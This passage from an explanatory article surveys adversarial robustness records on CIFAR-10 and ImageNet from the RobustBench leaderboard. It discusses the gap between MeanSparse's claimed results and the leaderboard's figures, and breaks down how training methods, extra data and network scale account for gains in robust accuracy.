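The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in their tables, for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, is 73.71%, from a 2024 WideResNet-94-16 with 93.68% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the highest is 59.68% at a budget of 4/255, from a Swin-L transformer with 78.62% clean accuracy. The next ImageNet network is 0.12 points lower, a difference of 6 images out of 5,000.

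Higher figures are also in circulation. *MeanSparse* (2024) modifies trained networks by suppressing small variations of their features around the mean, and claims records of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. RobustBench's tables give lower values:

| Dataset | Before MeanSparse | MeanSparse, as claimed | MeanSparse, in RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
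| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

On all three datasets, the lower value puts the modified network slightly below the original. The tables do not explain why the values differ. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard lists each defence's best known accuracy alongside its AutoAttack accuracy, so a stronger attack is a plausible reason. Until someone explains the difference, 73.71% and 59.68% are the safer figures to quote.

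These records have stood for some time. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10.

Robust networks also remain less accurate on clean images. Bunzel found that the ten most robust networks were on average 5.85 points below the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and 13.06 points below it on ImageNet. Across all robust networks whose exact architecture also had a published accuracy under ordinary training, the average gap was 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 points on ImageNet. These comparisons use published results with different training recipes, so they do not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

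### Where the gains came from

The best CIFAR-10 accuracy in RobustBench is almost 30 points above that of Mądry and colleagues' network. A series of networks from its tables gives a rough breakdown:

| Change | AutoAttack accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| New training methods, same WideResNet-34-10, no extra data | 44.04% to 56.17% | 12.1 |
| Larger network (WideResNet-70-16) and other training changes | 56.17% to 57.14% | 1.0 |
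| Extra real images, same network | 57.14% to 65.87% | 8.7 |
| Synthetic images from a better generator, same architecture | 65.87% to 70.69% | 4.8 |
| WideResNet-94-16, scaled up using scaling laws | 70.69% to 73.71% | 3.0 |

By this count, data accounts for at least 13 of the 30 points. The breakdown depends on the order of the steps, and only the extra-images row compares networks from a single paper. Increasing network size also helps more when there is more data. Going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 raised accuracy by 3.1 points with the extra real images, while going from WideResNet-34-20 to WideResNet-70-16 without them raised it by 0.3.

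Extra data explains little of the improvement in robust accuracy on ImageNet, since Bunzel counts only one network out of 30 that used it. A ResNet-50 from 2020 reached 34.96% robust accuracy. A ConvNeXt-T from 2023, with about as many weights, reached 49.46% because of a newer architecture and a better training recipe. The larger ConvNeXt-L from the same paper reached 57.70%.

The new training methods in the first row of the CIFAR-10 table mostly change the problem instead of solving it more exactly. TRADES, which reached 53.08% on the same architecture, changes the loss. The method that reached 56.17% also perturbs the weights during training, which helps the network do well on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter reached 53.42% in 2020 with PGD training and early stopping, on a network twice as wide.

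More exact attacks during training seem to have added little robustness. Single-step training with a random start reached 43.21% robust accuracy on a small ResNet-18, less than a point below Mądry and colleagues' much larger PGD-trained network. BETA-AT used far more attack steps than PGD training but gained less than a point under APGD. Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a deep network, so these comparisons do not rule out a larger gain from doing so.
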